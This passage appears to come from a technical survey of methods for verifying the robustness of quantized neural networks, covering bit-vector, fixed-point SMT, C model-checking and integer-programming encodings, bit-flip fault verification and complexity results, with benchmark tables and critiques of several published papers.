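Henzinger and colleagues tested a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. It has 52,650 parameters, and they trained it with 6-bit quantization. The baseline is the balanced encoding in Boolector, with either Lingeling or CaDiCaL as the underlying SAT solver, and the new version uses CaDiCaL. The table shows how many queries each version settled. The totals are slightly below the planned 50 or 100 images per radius, presumably because the researchers left out misclassified images.

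| Dataset | Radius (grey levels) | Queries | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | With simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| MNIST | 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST | 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 87 | 2 | 44 | 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

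By itself, replacing Lingeling with CaDiCaL raised the number of settled MNIST queries from 63 to 115. The simplifications raised it further, to 318. These totals include both proofs of robustness and adversarial inputs.

The median time per settled query on MNIST fell from 2,798 seconds with CaDiCaL to 5 seconds, and the mean fell from 3,931 to 90. On Fashion-MNIST, the median fell from 3,105 seconds to 4. These medians amount to speedups over CaDiCaL of about 560 times on MNIST and 780 times on Fashion-MNIST. The paper's claim of a speedup of over three orders of magnitude is true only relative to Lingeling, whose median on MNIST was 8,803 seconds.

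However, these times exclude timeouts. The baseline settled few queries other than those at radius 1, so its median covers mostly those, while the new version's median includes many harder queries. The speedup on identical queries would probably be larger.

Henzinger and colleagues then turned off one technique at a time and repeated the MNIST queries:

| Version | Settled, out of 391 | Total time on settled queries |
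|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| No reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| No reduction in bits | 315 | 5.1 h |
| No interval analysis | 107 | 126 h |
| No removal of clamp cases | 88 | 83.2 h |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using bounds from interval analysis to remove clamp cases. Without that step, the solver settled fewer queries than the plain baseline with CaDiCaL, so the other two techniques may do harm without it. Reducing bits gained only three queries. Total time was lower without bit reduction, but much of the difference could come from those three queries if they were slow.

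Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the other two techniques link previously independent variables, making Boolector's initial quick search less effective. But reusing multiplications may simply save little, since multiplying by a 6-bit constant takes at most about four additions and a solver can often merge identical products without help.

Clamp cases also help explain why larger radii are harder to verify. At a radius of 1, the bounds on each neuron are narrow, so many neurons can only be in one of the three cases (0, the maximum, or in between). As the radius grows, the bounds widen and the solver has to consider more combinations of cases. Stabilized training made binary networks easier to verify by reducing the number of combinations, and it might help here too, although neither group tried it.

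### A standard language for fixed-point numbers

An encoder that works directly with bit-vectors has to spell out every shift and every extra bit, and these details are easy to get wrong. *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard set of fixed-point types and operations for SMT solvers. A type specifies the total number of bits and the number of fractional bits. Multiplication and division specify whether to round up or down, and all arithmetic operations specify whether an overflow wraps around or saturates at the largest or smallest value.

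The definition also fixes the order of rounding and wrapping, which can change the result. For example, an unsigned format with 3 bits, 2 of them fractional, has a largest value of 1.75. If the format rounds up and wraps around at 2, and a calculation gives 1.875, rounding first gives 2, which wraps to 0. Wrapping first leaves 1.875 unchanged, and rounding then gives 2, which the format can't hold. Baranowski and colleagues therefore round first, as real fixed-point software usually does.

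The overflow rule also determines whether an encoding can use the balanced tree. Wraparound addition gives the same total in any order, but saturating addition may not. For example, a signed 4-bit number can be at most 7, so computing 7 + 5 − 6 from left to right saturates at 7 and then gives 1. Computing 5 − 6 first gives −1, and adding 7 then gives 6. The earlier encodings avoid this problem by making the sum wide enough that it never overflows. For a device with a narrow, saturating register, an exact encoding would have to add the terms in the same order as the device.

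Baranowski and colleagues translate fixed-point operations into either bit-vectors or real arithmetic. They compared the two translations on 218 problems adapted from a floating-point benchmark, each with four combinations of rounding and overflow rules. Bit-vectors usually did better, especially when overflow wraps around, because wrapping a bit-vector only requires dropping its top bits. In real arithmetic, it requires computing a remainder, which is hard for real-arithmetic solvers. Problems that used saturation instead were somewhat easier in real arithmetic.

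They also verified two very small 8-bit networks, using the bit-vector translation and Boolector. One network, with 4 inputs, 8 hidden neurons and 1 output, balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the possible cart positions and pole angles into 64 regions and checked whether the network could steer left, and whether it could steer right, in each region. When the pole leaned far enough to one side, the network always steered the same way, wherever the cart was. The threshold angle differed between the two sides, although the task is symmetric.

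The other network, which has 6 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, was used to repeat the exam-grade experiment. Changing only the gender could lower the predicted grade by 11.5 points for some hypothetical student, but it could not lower any such student's predicted grade by 11.75 points.

The theory makes encodings easier to write and compare, but it doesn't make the queries easier to solve, because the solver still receives bit-vectors. The theory also has no mode for rounding to the nearest value, which Zhang and colleagues assume for their networks, so an encoder would have to add half a step before rounding down.

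### Checking the C code itself

All of these encodings start from a mathematical description of the network, but the program on the device may contain a mistake that the description doesn't, such as a sum that overflows or a loop that skips an input. A software model checker avoids this problem by translating the program's source code into a formula instead.

Sena and colleagues apply the model checker ESBMC to networks written in C. The user replaces the concrete input with unknown values, then adds "assume" statements to restrict them, for example to images within the radius, and "assert" statements to require that the correct class has the highest score. ESBMC follows the program step by step, turns each assignment into a constraint, and uses an SMT solver to search for an input that violates an assertion.

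Several of the optimizations used by Sena and colleagues resemble the ones above. The researchers use the tool Frama-C to compute intervals for the program's variables, then insert these into the code as further "assume" statements. In one example, a neuron computes x + 4y from inputs that are 0 or 1, so the sum is never negative and ESBMC can drop the ReLU. ESBMC also removes code that can't affect the assertion, and it balances long sums. The researchers found balancing crucial, and with it, reordering the operations in the source code didn't change the verification time.

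They also support curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, which they replace with a lookup table. If the function's slope is at most λ over an interval of length L, a table with

1 + L × λ/ε entries

has an error of at most ε. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so covering the range from −20 to 20 with an error of 0.01 takes 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries. The proof then applies to a network that uses the table. Sena and colleagues advise keeping ε well below the rounding step of the fixed-point format. With 8 fractional bits, the step is about 0.004, so 1,001 entries aren't enough. An error of a tenth of a step would take about 25,600.

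Their fixed-point arithmetic may also differ from that of the earlier encodings. Their example code returns every product in the network's format, so it presumably rounds each one, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues round only the sum. With 2 fractional bits, 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 rounds down to 0.25. Adding two such products gives 0.5 if each is rounded first and 0.75 if only the sum is rounded.

Sena and colleagues proved the property or found a counterexample in 52 test cases, and they report that verifying networks with hundreds of neurons takes less than an hour. The classifiers they trained themselves are much smaller. One has 7 hidden neurons and identifies iris flowers, and the other has 14 hidden neurons and recognizes vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images.

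### How reliable are software verifiers on network code?

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) reported discouraging results from a larger test in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Their benchmark contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. About half of the programs satisfy their stated property. Most of the expected answers come from exhaustive testing or from how the programs were built, but some "safe" labels rely on earlier verifiers that ignore floating-point rounding. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program.

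| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

A wrong "safe" verdict is more serious than a false alarm. If the verifier supplies an input with a false alarm, the user can run the program on it and see that nothing goes wrong, but there is no such check for a wrong "safe" verdict. Only PeSCo returned wrong "safe" verdicts. CBMC's 66 "safe" verdicts were all correct, but more than a quarter of its 426 "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms.

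Over half of CBMC's false alarms concerned single mathematical or activation functions, many of which call C's standard math library. When Manino and colleagues supplied source code for these library functions, nearly all the false alarms on programs that call them disappeared. A fixed-point network with clamped ReLU activations doesn't need this library, so it should avoid that source of error.

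The verifiers did best on single layers with 2 to 10 values, where they gave correct answers for an average of 42% of the programs. In every category of complete networks, the average was below 10%. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 programs in a category of networks with two hidden layers, and 10 of those 16 had four neurons per layer. The benchmark also includes 331 programs based on networks of 64 to 512 neurons from the annual competition for neural network verifiers. CBMC solved 80 of these, and no other tool solved any.

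The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs and gave 10 wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 programs. An earlier bug had caused 295 wrong answers, and the developers found it only after the first version of the benchmark came out.

All of these programs use floating-point numbers, so the results may be too pessimistic for fixed-point networks. Floating-point addition needs a much larger circuit than integer addition because it has to align the two numbers, add them and round the result. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) compares integer and floating-point versions of queries about short sums of products in a 4-bit number format. For two products, cvc5 proved the integer version in about half a second but had not proved the floating-point version after an hour. The choice of solver also matters, since Bitwuzla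 proved that floating-point version in 14 seconds. But with eight products, Bitwuzla took more than 19 hours on the floating-point version, while cvc5 proved the integer version in 5 seconds. The integer versions used linear inequalities over ordinary integers instead of bit-vectors, so they needed no circuits for individual bits.

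## How are multi-bit networks verified with integer programming?

An integer-programming solver can treat an activation as a whole number instead of a string of bits. Two linear inequalities then express the rounding, and variables that are 0 or 1 select which case of the clamp applies. Two groups published such encodings in October 2022, and each described its own as the first. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, mixes integer and real-valued variables, while QVIP, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, uses only integers. Both use the solver Gurobi. QVIP was more than 300 times faster than the improved bit-vector encoding of Henzinger and colleagues on the queries that encoding could solve.

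### Rounding and clamping as inequalities

The bit-vector example was a neuron with weights 3 and −2 and bias 1. Its weighted sum is

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

The neuron divides s by 4, rounds down to an integer t, and clamps t to the range from 0 to 3. The sum is already linear. For the rounding, Mistry and colleagues require t to be a whole number with

s/4 − 0.75 ≤ t ≤ s/4

If x₁ is 6 and x₂ is 1, then s/4 is 4.25, so t lies between 3.5 and 4.25 and must be 4. The constant 0.75 works because s/4 is a multiple of 1/4, so rounding down removes at most 3/4. Any constant that is at least 0.75 and less than 1 gives the same result.

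Over the allowed inputs, t lies between 1 and 4, so only the upper clamp matters. A switch variable d, which is 0 or 1, selects the case:

y ≤ t, y ≤ 3, y ≥ t − M × d, y ≥ 3 − M × (1 − d)

If d is 0, the first and third inequalities make the output y equal to t. If d is 1, the second and fourth make it 3. The constant M only has to be large enough that the unused inequality has no effect, and with the known bounds on t, M = 2 is enough. Mistry and colleagues don't compute such bounds, so they need a very large M and extra switches for the lower clamp and the ReLU.

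The integer program encodes the whole neuron with six inequalities, two integer variables and one switch. In the bit-vector version, two 6-bit additions alone take about 170 clauses. Using more bits makes the bit-vector formula longer but changes only the constants in the integer program.

Mistry and colleagues support only saturating overflow, because wraparound is hard to express in linear constraints. Their formula for the saturation limits gives −128 and 127 for a signed 8-bit number, but their worked examples clamp at −256 and 255, which would take 9 bits. If the tool uses the wider range, its proofs may not hold on an 8-bit device whenever an activation exceeds 127.

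QVIP handles rounding and clamping together, with one 0-or-1 variable for each possible output. The example neuron can output 1, 2 or 3, so it needs three:

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1

y = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃

v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ ≤ s/4 < 2v₁ + 3v₂ + 5v₃

When s/4 is 4.25, only v₃ = 1 satisfies the last line, so y is 3. QVIP itself rounds to the nearest integer, which moves the boundaries to half-integers. Gurobi doesn't accept strict inequalities, so QVIP replaces "<" with "≤" and adds a small constant ε to the left side. In this example, ε can be anything below 1/4, the spacing between possible values of s/4.

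Each neuron needs four constraints at any bit width, but a 10-bit neuron starts with 1,024 of these variables. Interval analysis removes the variables for outputs the neuron cannot produce. In the first section's fixed-point example, it leaves 9 of 64 variables for the neuron with weights 9 and −20.

QVIP can also limit the number of changed pixels, their total change, or the Euclidean distance. The published interval formula for Euclidean distance appears to be wrong, because it lets each pixel change by only √r at radius r. At radius 4, a single pixel can change by 4, but the formula allows 2, so the analysis could exclude possible outputs. The experiments use only the l-infinity distance, so this doesn't affect them.

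### Why linear constraints help

The linear relaxation, in which an integer-programming solver drops the whole-number requirement, often rules out a counterexample without any case splits.

Suppose a second neuron has the sum s′ = −3x₁ + 2x₂ + 20, with the same division and clamp, and the query asks whether both neurons can output 3. Interval analysis can't rule this out, because each neuron can output 3 for some input. But neither output can exceed its scaled sum, so

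y + y′ ≤ s/4 + s′/4 = 21/4

The total is at most 5.25, so it can't be 6. The solver derives this bound by adding two inequalities. In a bit-blasted formula, no single clause expresses that s and s′ always add up to 21, so a SAT solver has to derive the conflict from the bits and carries of several additions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the many "if" expressions and binary constants in the bit-vector formulas slow down the SMT solver. Neither group tested the effect of the linear relaxation separately from other differences between the solvers.

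### The first experiments with Gurobi

Mistry and colleagues compared their encoding with the bit-vector translation of Baranowski and colleagues, which they ran in Boolector. That translation lacks the simplifications of Henzinger and colleagues. All the networks used 8-bit numbers. The time limit was 60 seconds for the smallest MNIST network, two hours for TwinStream and one hour for the rest. The table shows how many queries each version settled.

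| Benchmark | Queries | MILP, 1 thread | MILP, 8 threads | Bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 0 |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 0 |
| MNIST, competition network, same layers | 15 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Vehicle collision prediction | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| TwinStream (artificial networks) | 81 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
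| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 180 | 140 | 160 | 175 |

The paper gives a radius only for the competition network, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding the inputs makes that query easier than the radius suggests, because with 5 fractional bits, a black pixel that may rise by 0.05 has only two possible values, 0 and 1/32.

Bit-vector solving settled more queries on ACAS Xu, but the single-threaded MILP version had a lower median time on the queries it settled, 3.4 seconds compared with 98. Mistry and colleagues suspect that Gurobi sometimes got stuck in an unhelpful part of the search. Running eight differently configured copies halved the number of timeouts. ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs, so a SAT solver has few input bits to try, and they have six hidden layers, each of which can loosen the linear relaxation.

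Mistry and colleagues also compared their method with the bit-vector encoding of Henzinger and colleagues, using the latter's MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. They report that MILP settled all 800 queries within 180 seconds, while the bit-vector method timed out on 288. The figure of 288 is too high. It equals 800 minus the 512 queries that Henzinger and colleagues settled, but Henzinger and colleagues ran only 655, so 143 were unsettled. The mean and median times for the bit-vector method are also the same in both papers, so Mistry and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the tool.

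The arithmetic may differ too. Mistry and colleagues used 2 fractional bits throughout, while QVIP's 6-bit networks, trained with the code of Henzinger and colleagues, have 5 fractional bits for weights. A weight of 0.1 rounds to 3/32 with 5 fractional bits but to 0 with 2. On MNIST, the median times were nearly the same, 5.4 seconds for MILP and 5 seconds for bit-vectors, so the reported 15-fold speedup comes from the slowest queries.

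### QVIP against bit-vectors

Zhang and colleagues reran the bit-vector tool on the same 6-bit networks and queries as QVIP, which makes their comparison more reliable. The queries used radii of 1 to 4 grey levels, and each had a two-hour limit. The table shows the number of settled queries, calculated from their percentages.

| Network | Queries | Bit-vectors | QVIP, 1 thread | QVIP, 28 threads |
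|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 hidden neurons | 391 | 315 | 391 | 391 |
| MNIST, 100 hidden neurons | 393 | 108 | 366 | 375 |
| MNIST, layers of 64 and 32 | 196 | 24 | 122 | 133 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 64 hidden neurons | 264 | 193 | 263 | 263 |

The bit-vector tool took 13.7 hours in total for the 640 queries it settled, while QVIP took less than two and a half minutes for the same queries on a single thread.

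The first and last networks come from Henzinger and colleagues, who describe them as having two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. Zhang and colleagues list only one layer of 64, and the results suggest that they are correct. On the first network, the bit-vector tool settled 315 queries, close to the 318 in the original experiment. On a newly trained network with both layers, it settled only 24 of 196. If the original network had one hidden layer, part of the apparent speedup over the earlier times of Giacobbe and colleagues came from using a smaller network.

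Zhang and colleagues then tested QVIP with 4 to 10 bits and radii up to 30. They state that the tool scales to 894 neurons, but 784 of these are input pixels, and no network had more than 100 hidden neurons. The next table shows the share of queries settled on the hardest architecture, which has layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Each entry covers 46 to 50 queries.

| Bits | Radius 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
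|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 45% | 26% | 33% | 75% | 89% |
| 6 | 96% | 24% | 4% | 10% | 30% | 74% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With bit-vectors, each extra bit roughly doubled the solving time. With integer programming, the 8-bit and 10-bit networks were much easier to verify than the 6-bit one, although their neurons have more possible outputs. One likely reason is that these networks were more robust, which leaves a wider margin for the proof. Finer rounding also tightens the relaxation, in which the solver drops the whole-number requirement and a rounded value can be anywhere within half a step of the unrounded one. Half a step is 1/8 for QVIP's 4-bit activations and 1/512 for its 10-bit ones.

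At 4 and 6 bits, medium radii were the hardest to verify, as they were for CPLEX on ternary networks. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest radii for the network with 100 hidden neurons were near the point where images stop being robust.

### Finding the largest robust radius

QVIP can also compute the largest radius at which a network is robust on a given image. Zhang and colleagues use binary search for this, which works because a network that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one. A solver could also maximize the radius directly, but in preliminary tests this worked only on small networks.

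Suppose the largest radius at which the network is robust is 13. The search first checks radii 1 and 10, where the network is robust, then 20, where it isn't. It then checks 15 (not robust), 12 (robust), 13 (robust) and 14 (not robust), and returns 13 after seven queries.

The searches in the earlier comparison of 4-bit and 6-bit networks were limited to two hours per image, and those that finished took about 17 minutes on average. Every search must solve the queries just below and just above the answer, which are usually the hardest.

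### Networks quantized with PyTorch

QVIP and the encoding of Mistry and colleagues assume that rescaling is a bit shift, but common software libraries use a more flexible scheme. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents EQV, a tool for networks quantized with PyTorch.

PyTorch stores a real number r as r/S + Z rounded to an integer, where the scale S can be any positive real number and the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero. For example, 0.5 becomes 35 when S = 0.02 and Z = 10. A neuron subtracts the zero points from its inputs and weights, computes the weighted sum, multiplies it by a ratio of scales, and adds the bias and its own zero point. It then rounds the result, clamps it to the range from 0 to 255, and applies ReLU by raising any value below its zero point to that zero point.

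EQV encodes the rounding with two inequalities, as before, and the clamps with switches. It merges batch normalization into the weights, as PyTorch does, and the ReLU into the lower clamp. Two faster methods support the integer program.

The first is bound propagation in Marabou, which gives tighter bounds than interval analysis. Huang and colleagues had to express the new operations in terms Marabou already handles. Rounding can change a value by at most 0.5, and an upper clamp at 3 equals

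3 − ReLU(3 − t)

This gives 3 when t is 4, and 2 when t is 2. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove robustness without Gurobi. Otherwise they simplify the integer program.

The second method is a gradient-based search for attacks. Rounding, like the sign function, has no useful gradient, so EQV rounds when it computes the network's output but treats rounding as if it changed nothing when it computes the gradient. Leaving out the rounding altogether would be simpler, but errors in the gradient would accumulate from layer to layer.

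Huang and colleagues tested five fully connected and two small convolutional networks on MNIST, with 100 images per radius. The table shows how many queries each version settled within 300 seconds.

| Network | Radius 4: ILP only | With bounds | Full EQV | Radius 16: ILP only | With bounds | Full EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 40 | 85 |
| 2 × 100 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 2 | 6 | 27 |
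| 3 × 100 | 5 | 92 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 46 |
| 2 × 256 | 33 | 89 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 × 512 | 3 | 84 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 6 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 89 | 90 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 7 | 98 | 99 | 7 | 45 | 79 |

Bounds account for most of the improvement at radius 4, where most images are robust. At radius 16, the gradient search contributes more because attacks are common. On the largest network, with 30 minutes per query, EQV proved 88% of the images robust at radius 4, but only 16% at radius 8 and 1% at radius 12. Running the integer program and the bound propagation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

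EQV also settled far more queries than QVIP, but Huang and colleagues present that comparison only as a reference point, because QVIP doesn't support PyTorch's quantization scheme and had to run on different weights. On the network with 100 hidden neurons, QVIP timed out on all 100 queries at radius 8. In its own paper, QVIP settled every query on an 8-bit network with the same layers at radii up to 20, in less than four seconds on average. How a network was trained and quantized can evidently matter more than its size.

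Newer work has mostly taken other directions. The 2025 integer-programming study by Kim and Luedtke covers binary networks and mainly limits the total change across all pixels instead of the largest change to any single pixel. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies real-valued networks when an attacker can change a few pixels freely. With three to six changeable pixels, a plain MILP encoding in Gurobi settled no queries about convolutional networks, while a search designed for the problem still worked. A specialized search might also help with quantized networks.

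### How exact is "exact"?

All three groups describe their integer programs as sound and complete, which is true if the solver makes no arithmetic errors. But Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic. By default, it accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001, and it treats a number within 0.00001 of an integer as an integer. Bit-vector solvers don't have this problem, because they work with Boolean values.

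A very large M can make such tolerances produce wrong results. Suppose M is a million in the clamp example and the solver sets d to 0.000004, which it accepts as 0. The inequality y ≥ t − M × d then becomes y ≥ t − 4. If t is 4, the solver can set the output to 0, although the real neuron outputs 3. With M = 2, the same error is negligible, so tight bounds improve accuracy as well as speed. Mistry and colleagues reduce this risk by setting the integer tolerance to 0.000000001, the strictest value Gurobi allows.

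The rounding constant used by Mistry and colleagues creates another problem. In the example, it can be anything from 0.75 up to 1, and 0.875 would leave a margin of 1/8 on both sides. But they recommend 1 − 2^(−2B) for numbers with B bits. At 8 bits, this is 0.000015 below 1, which is still more than the solver's default constraint tolerance. From 10 bits upwards, the gap is smaller than the tolerance, so the solver can round an exact integer down to the next lower one. They consider precision problems unlikely at small bit widths, but they also tested formats with up to 16 bits, and the solver settings they list don't include a stricter constraint tolerance.

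These errors add behaviours that the real network doesn't have, so they can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

An ε that is too large can also cause a false proof by excluding a real counterexample, as in Marabou. This is easy to avoid in QVIP because the scaled sums are evenly spaced. Even at 10 bits they are about 0.002 apart, far more than the solver's tolerance. PyTorch's arbitrary scales don't guarantee such a gap. If a neuron's sum has a million possible values, one of them will typically fall within about a millionth of a rounding boundary. A safe ε must then be smaller than that, which may put it below the solver's tolerance. Huang and colleagues say that a suitable ε can be found from the scales, but they don't discuss the solver's tolerance.

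Rounding errors inside the solver could also make it discard a case that contains a real attack. Software bugs are another risk. *FocusBranch* reports that auto_LiRPA, a widely used verifier for real-valued networks, returned "verified" on some queries with known adversarial inputs. The method is sound, so the error was in the implementation.

An exact solver would compute with fractions instead of floating-point numbers. This is feasible in principle because the fractions in a linear program's solution grow in length only polynomially with the size of the problem, as Alsmann and colleagues point out. The open-source solver SCIP has a mode that does this.

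A solver could also produce a checkable proof, as CryptoMiniSat-BNN does for binary networks. In the two-neuron example, a checker following the proof would add two inequalities to get y + y′ ≤ 21/4, which contradicts y + y′ = 6. The checker only has to repeat these additions exactly and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. Someone would still have to check that the constraints describe the device correctly.

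An exact solver could be much slower than Gurobi, but none of the three groups tested one. Mistry and colleagues did try two open-source solvers, CBC and GLPK, on the 500 collision queries, though neither is exact. Excluding the time to build the constraints, Gurobi took 46 seconds in total, CBC took 1,593 seconds, and GLPK took 11,588 seconds, with 191 timeouts.

### Faults in stored weights

Integer programming can also search over a network's weights. An attacker can sometimes flip a bit in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, a technique called Rowhammer. For example, flipping the sign bit changes an 8-bit weight from 85 to −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether any such flip in a single weight or bias can change the predicted class.

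Testing every fault separately takes too long. An 8-bit network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has about 110,000 weights and biases, so there are almost 880,000 ways to flip one bit. BFAVerifier first replaces one weight at a time with an interval that contains all its possible faulty values and propagates bounds through the network. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the interval and tries again. This stage was up to 30 times faster than checking each fault separately.

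The weights that remain suspicious go into a mixed-integer program for Gurobi. For the weight of 85, the program contains

w = 85 − δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 8δ₄ − 16δ₅ + 32δ₆ − 64δ₇ − 128δ₈

where each δ is 0 or 1 and represents one flipped bit. Exactly one δ can be 1 across all suspicious weights. A fault with several flipped bits in the same weight gets its own δ. Multiplying a variable weight by a variable activation isn't linear, but each product of a δ and an activation is either zero or the activation itself, so a switch can express it.

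Only the weights and biases are quantized here. The network converts them back to floating-point numbers before computing, so the integer program doesn't need to model rounded activations, but it also doesn't reproduce the network's arithmetic bit for bit.

The experiments allowed up to 1, 2 or 4 flipped bits at image radii of 0, 2 and 4, and each query had one hour. BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 queries on the smaller MNIST networks, which had three or five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The next table shows the results on 20 images per network, with 8-bit weights, one flipped bit and an unaltered image.

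| Hidden layers | No harmful flip exists | Harmful flip found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 0 | 20 |

One flipped bit could change the prediction in 69 of 120 cases, although the bounds alone showed that over 99% of each network's weights and biases were safe. Larger networks aren't reliably safer, since the one with five layers of 50 neurons was vulnerable on every image. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the list of suspicious weights to decide which parts of memory to protect.

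On ACAS Xu, BFAVerifier found a harmful fault in 133 of 165 queries, proved that none exists in 14, and timed out on 18. On MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, it proved 316 of 360 queries safe, found harmful faults in 10, and left 34 unsettled. The bounds alone were enough for 302 of the 316 proofs.

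## Is verifying a quantized network harder in theory?

Checking the robustness of an 8-bit network is no harder in theory than verifying a real-valued ReLU network, since both problems are NP-complete. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that a more general version of the quantized problem is PSPACE-hard, and they gave this as part of the reason that verifiers can handle only small quantized networks. Neither quantization nor the specification language is enough by itself to cause this extra hardness, although Alsmann and colleagues later argued that it comes from the specification language rather than quantization.

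### NP and PSPACE

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness that a computer can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean polynomial in the length of the problem's description. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP because a computer can try every witness in turn, reusing the same memory. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

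In verification, the answer "yes" means that a counterexample exists. Proving robustness means proving that the answer is "no", and there may be no short proof of that even when every adversarial input is short.

### Why real-valued networks are NP-complete

The obvious witness is the adversarial input, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and an early proof by Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, did not show that a short input always exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, instead use the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU outputs its sum or zero. Fixing the pattern makes every neuron linear, so the query becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. A linear program that has a solution also has one with polynomially many digits, so whenever an adversarial input exists, a short one does too.

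To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they turn a Boolean formula into a network. True is 1, false is 0, and the clause (a or b or c) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 if none is. The network represents the negation of a variable a as 1 − a. It adds up the clause values, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses.

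However, the inputs are real numbers, and setting them all to 1/2 makes every three-literal clause output 1. The network therefore needs a test that rejects such values. The test in the proof by Katz and colleagues accepted 1/2, so every formula would have looked satisfiable. Katz and colleagues later repaired it, and Sälzer and Lange give another repair:

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

This is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

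The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, networks in which each neuron has at most two inputs, and networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. Sparse and ternary networks are therefore no easier in the worst case, even though Narodytska and colleagues went from solving no queries to solving nearly all of them by using sparse ternary weights.

### Truth tables packed into wide numbers

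Henzinger and colleagues' PSPACE-hardness proof depends on how the problem states the bit width. The width 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a number of that width has a million bits. The specification can apply bitwise "and", "or" and "not" to such numbers and test whether two of them are equal.

The proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An example is "for every a there is a b such that for every c, both (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) hold". The value of b may depend on a but not on c. If c is true, both clauses hold. If c is false, they hold only when b is the opposite of a. The formula is true because b can be chosen this way for every a.

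The next table lists all four combinations of a and c.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both clauses hold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a 4-bit number. The specification applies the clauses bit by bit to the rows for a, b and c and requires every bit of the result to be 1, which checks all four cases at once.

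The network outputs the fixed rows 0101 for a and 0011 for c. For the b row, it repeats two bits from a free input, here 10, to get 1010. The repetition prevents b from depending on c. Otherwise b could be 0011, a copy of c.

Neurons can build these patterns by shifting and adding. Shifting 1111 two places to the right gives 0011, and adding 1000 to a copy shifted by two places gives 1010. Each such addition doubles the number of repetitions, so the network stays small. (Two of the shift amounts in the published proof appear to be misprints, but the construction works with the right ones.)

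With 30 "for every" variables, the rows need a width of 2³⁰ bits (over a billion), but that width takes only 31 binary digits to write. If the formula has 60 variables in total, the network needs at most 3,904 neurons. All its weights are −1, 0 or 1, so the hardness doesn't come from multi-bit weights.

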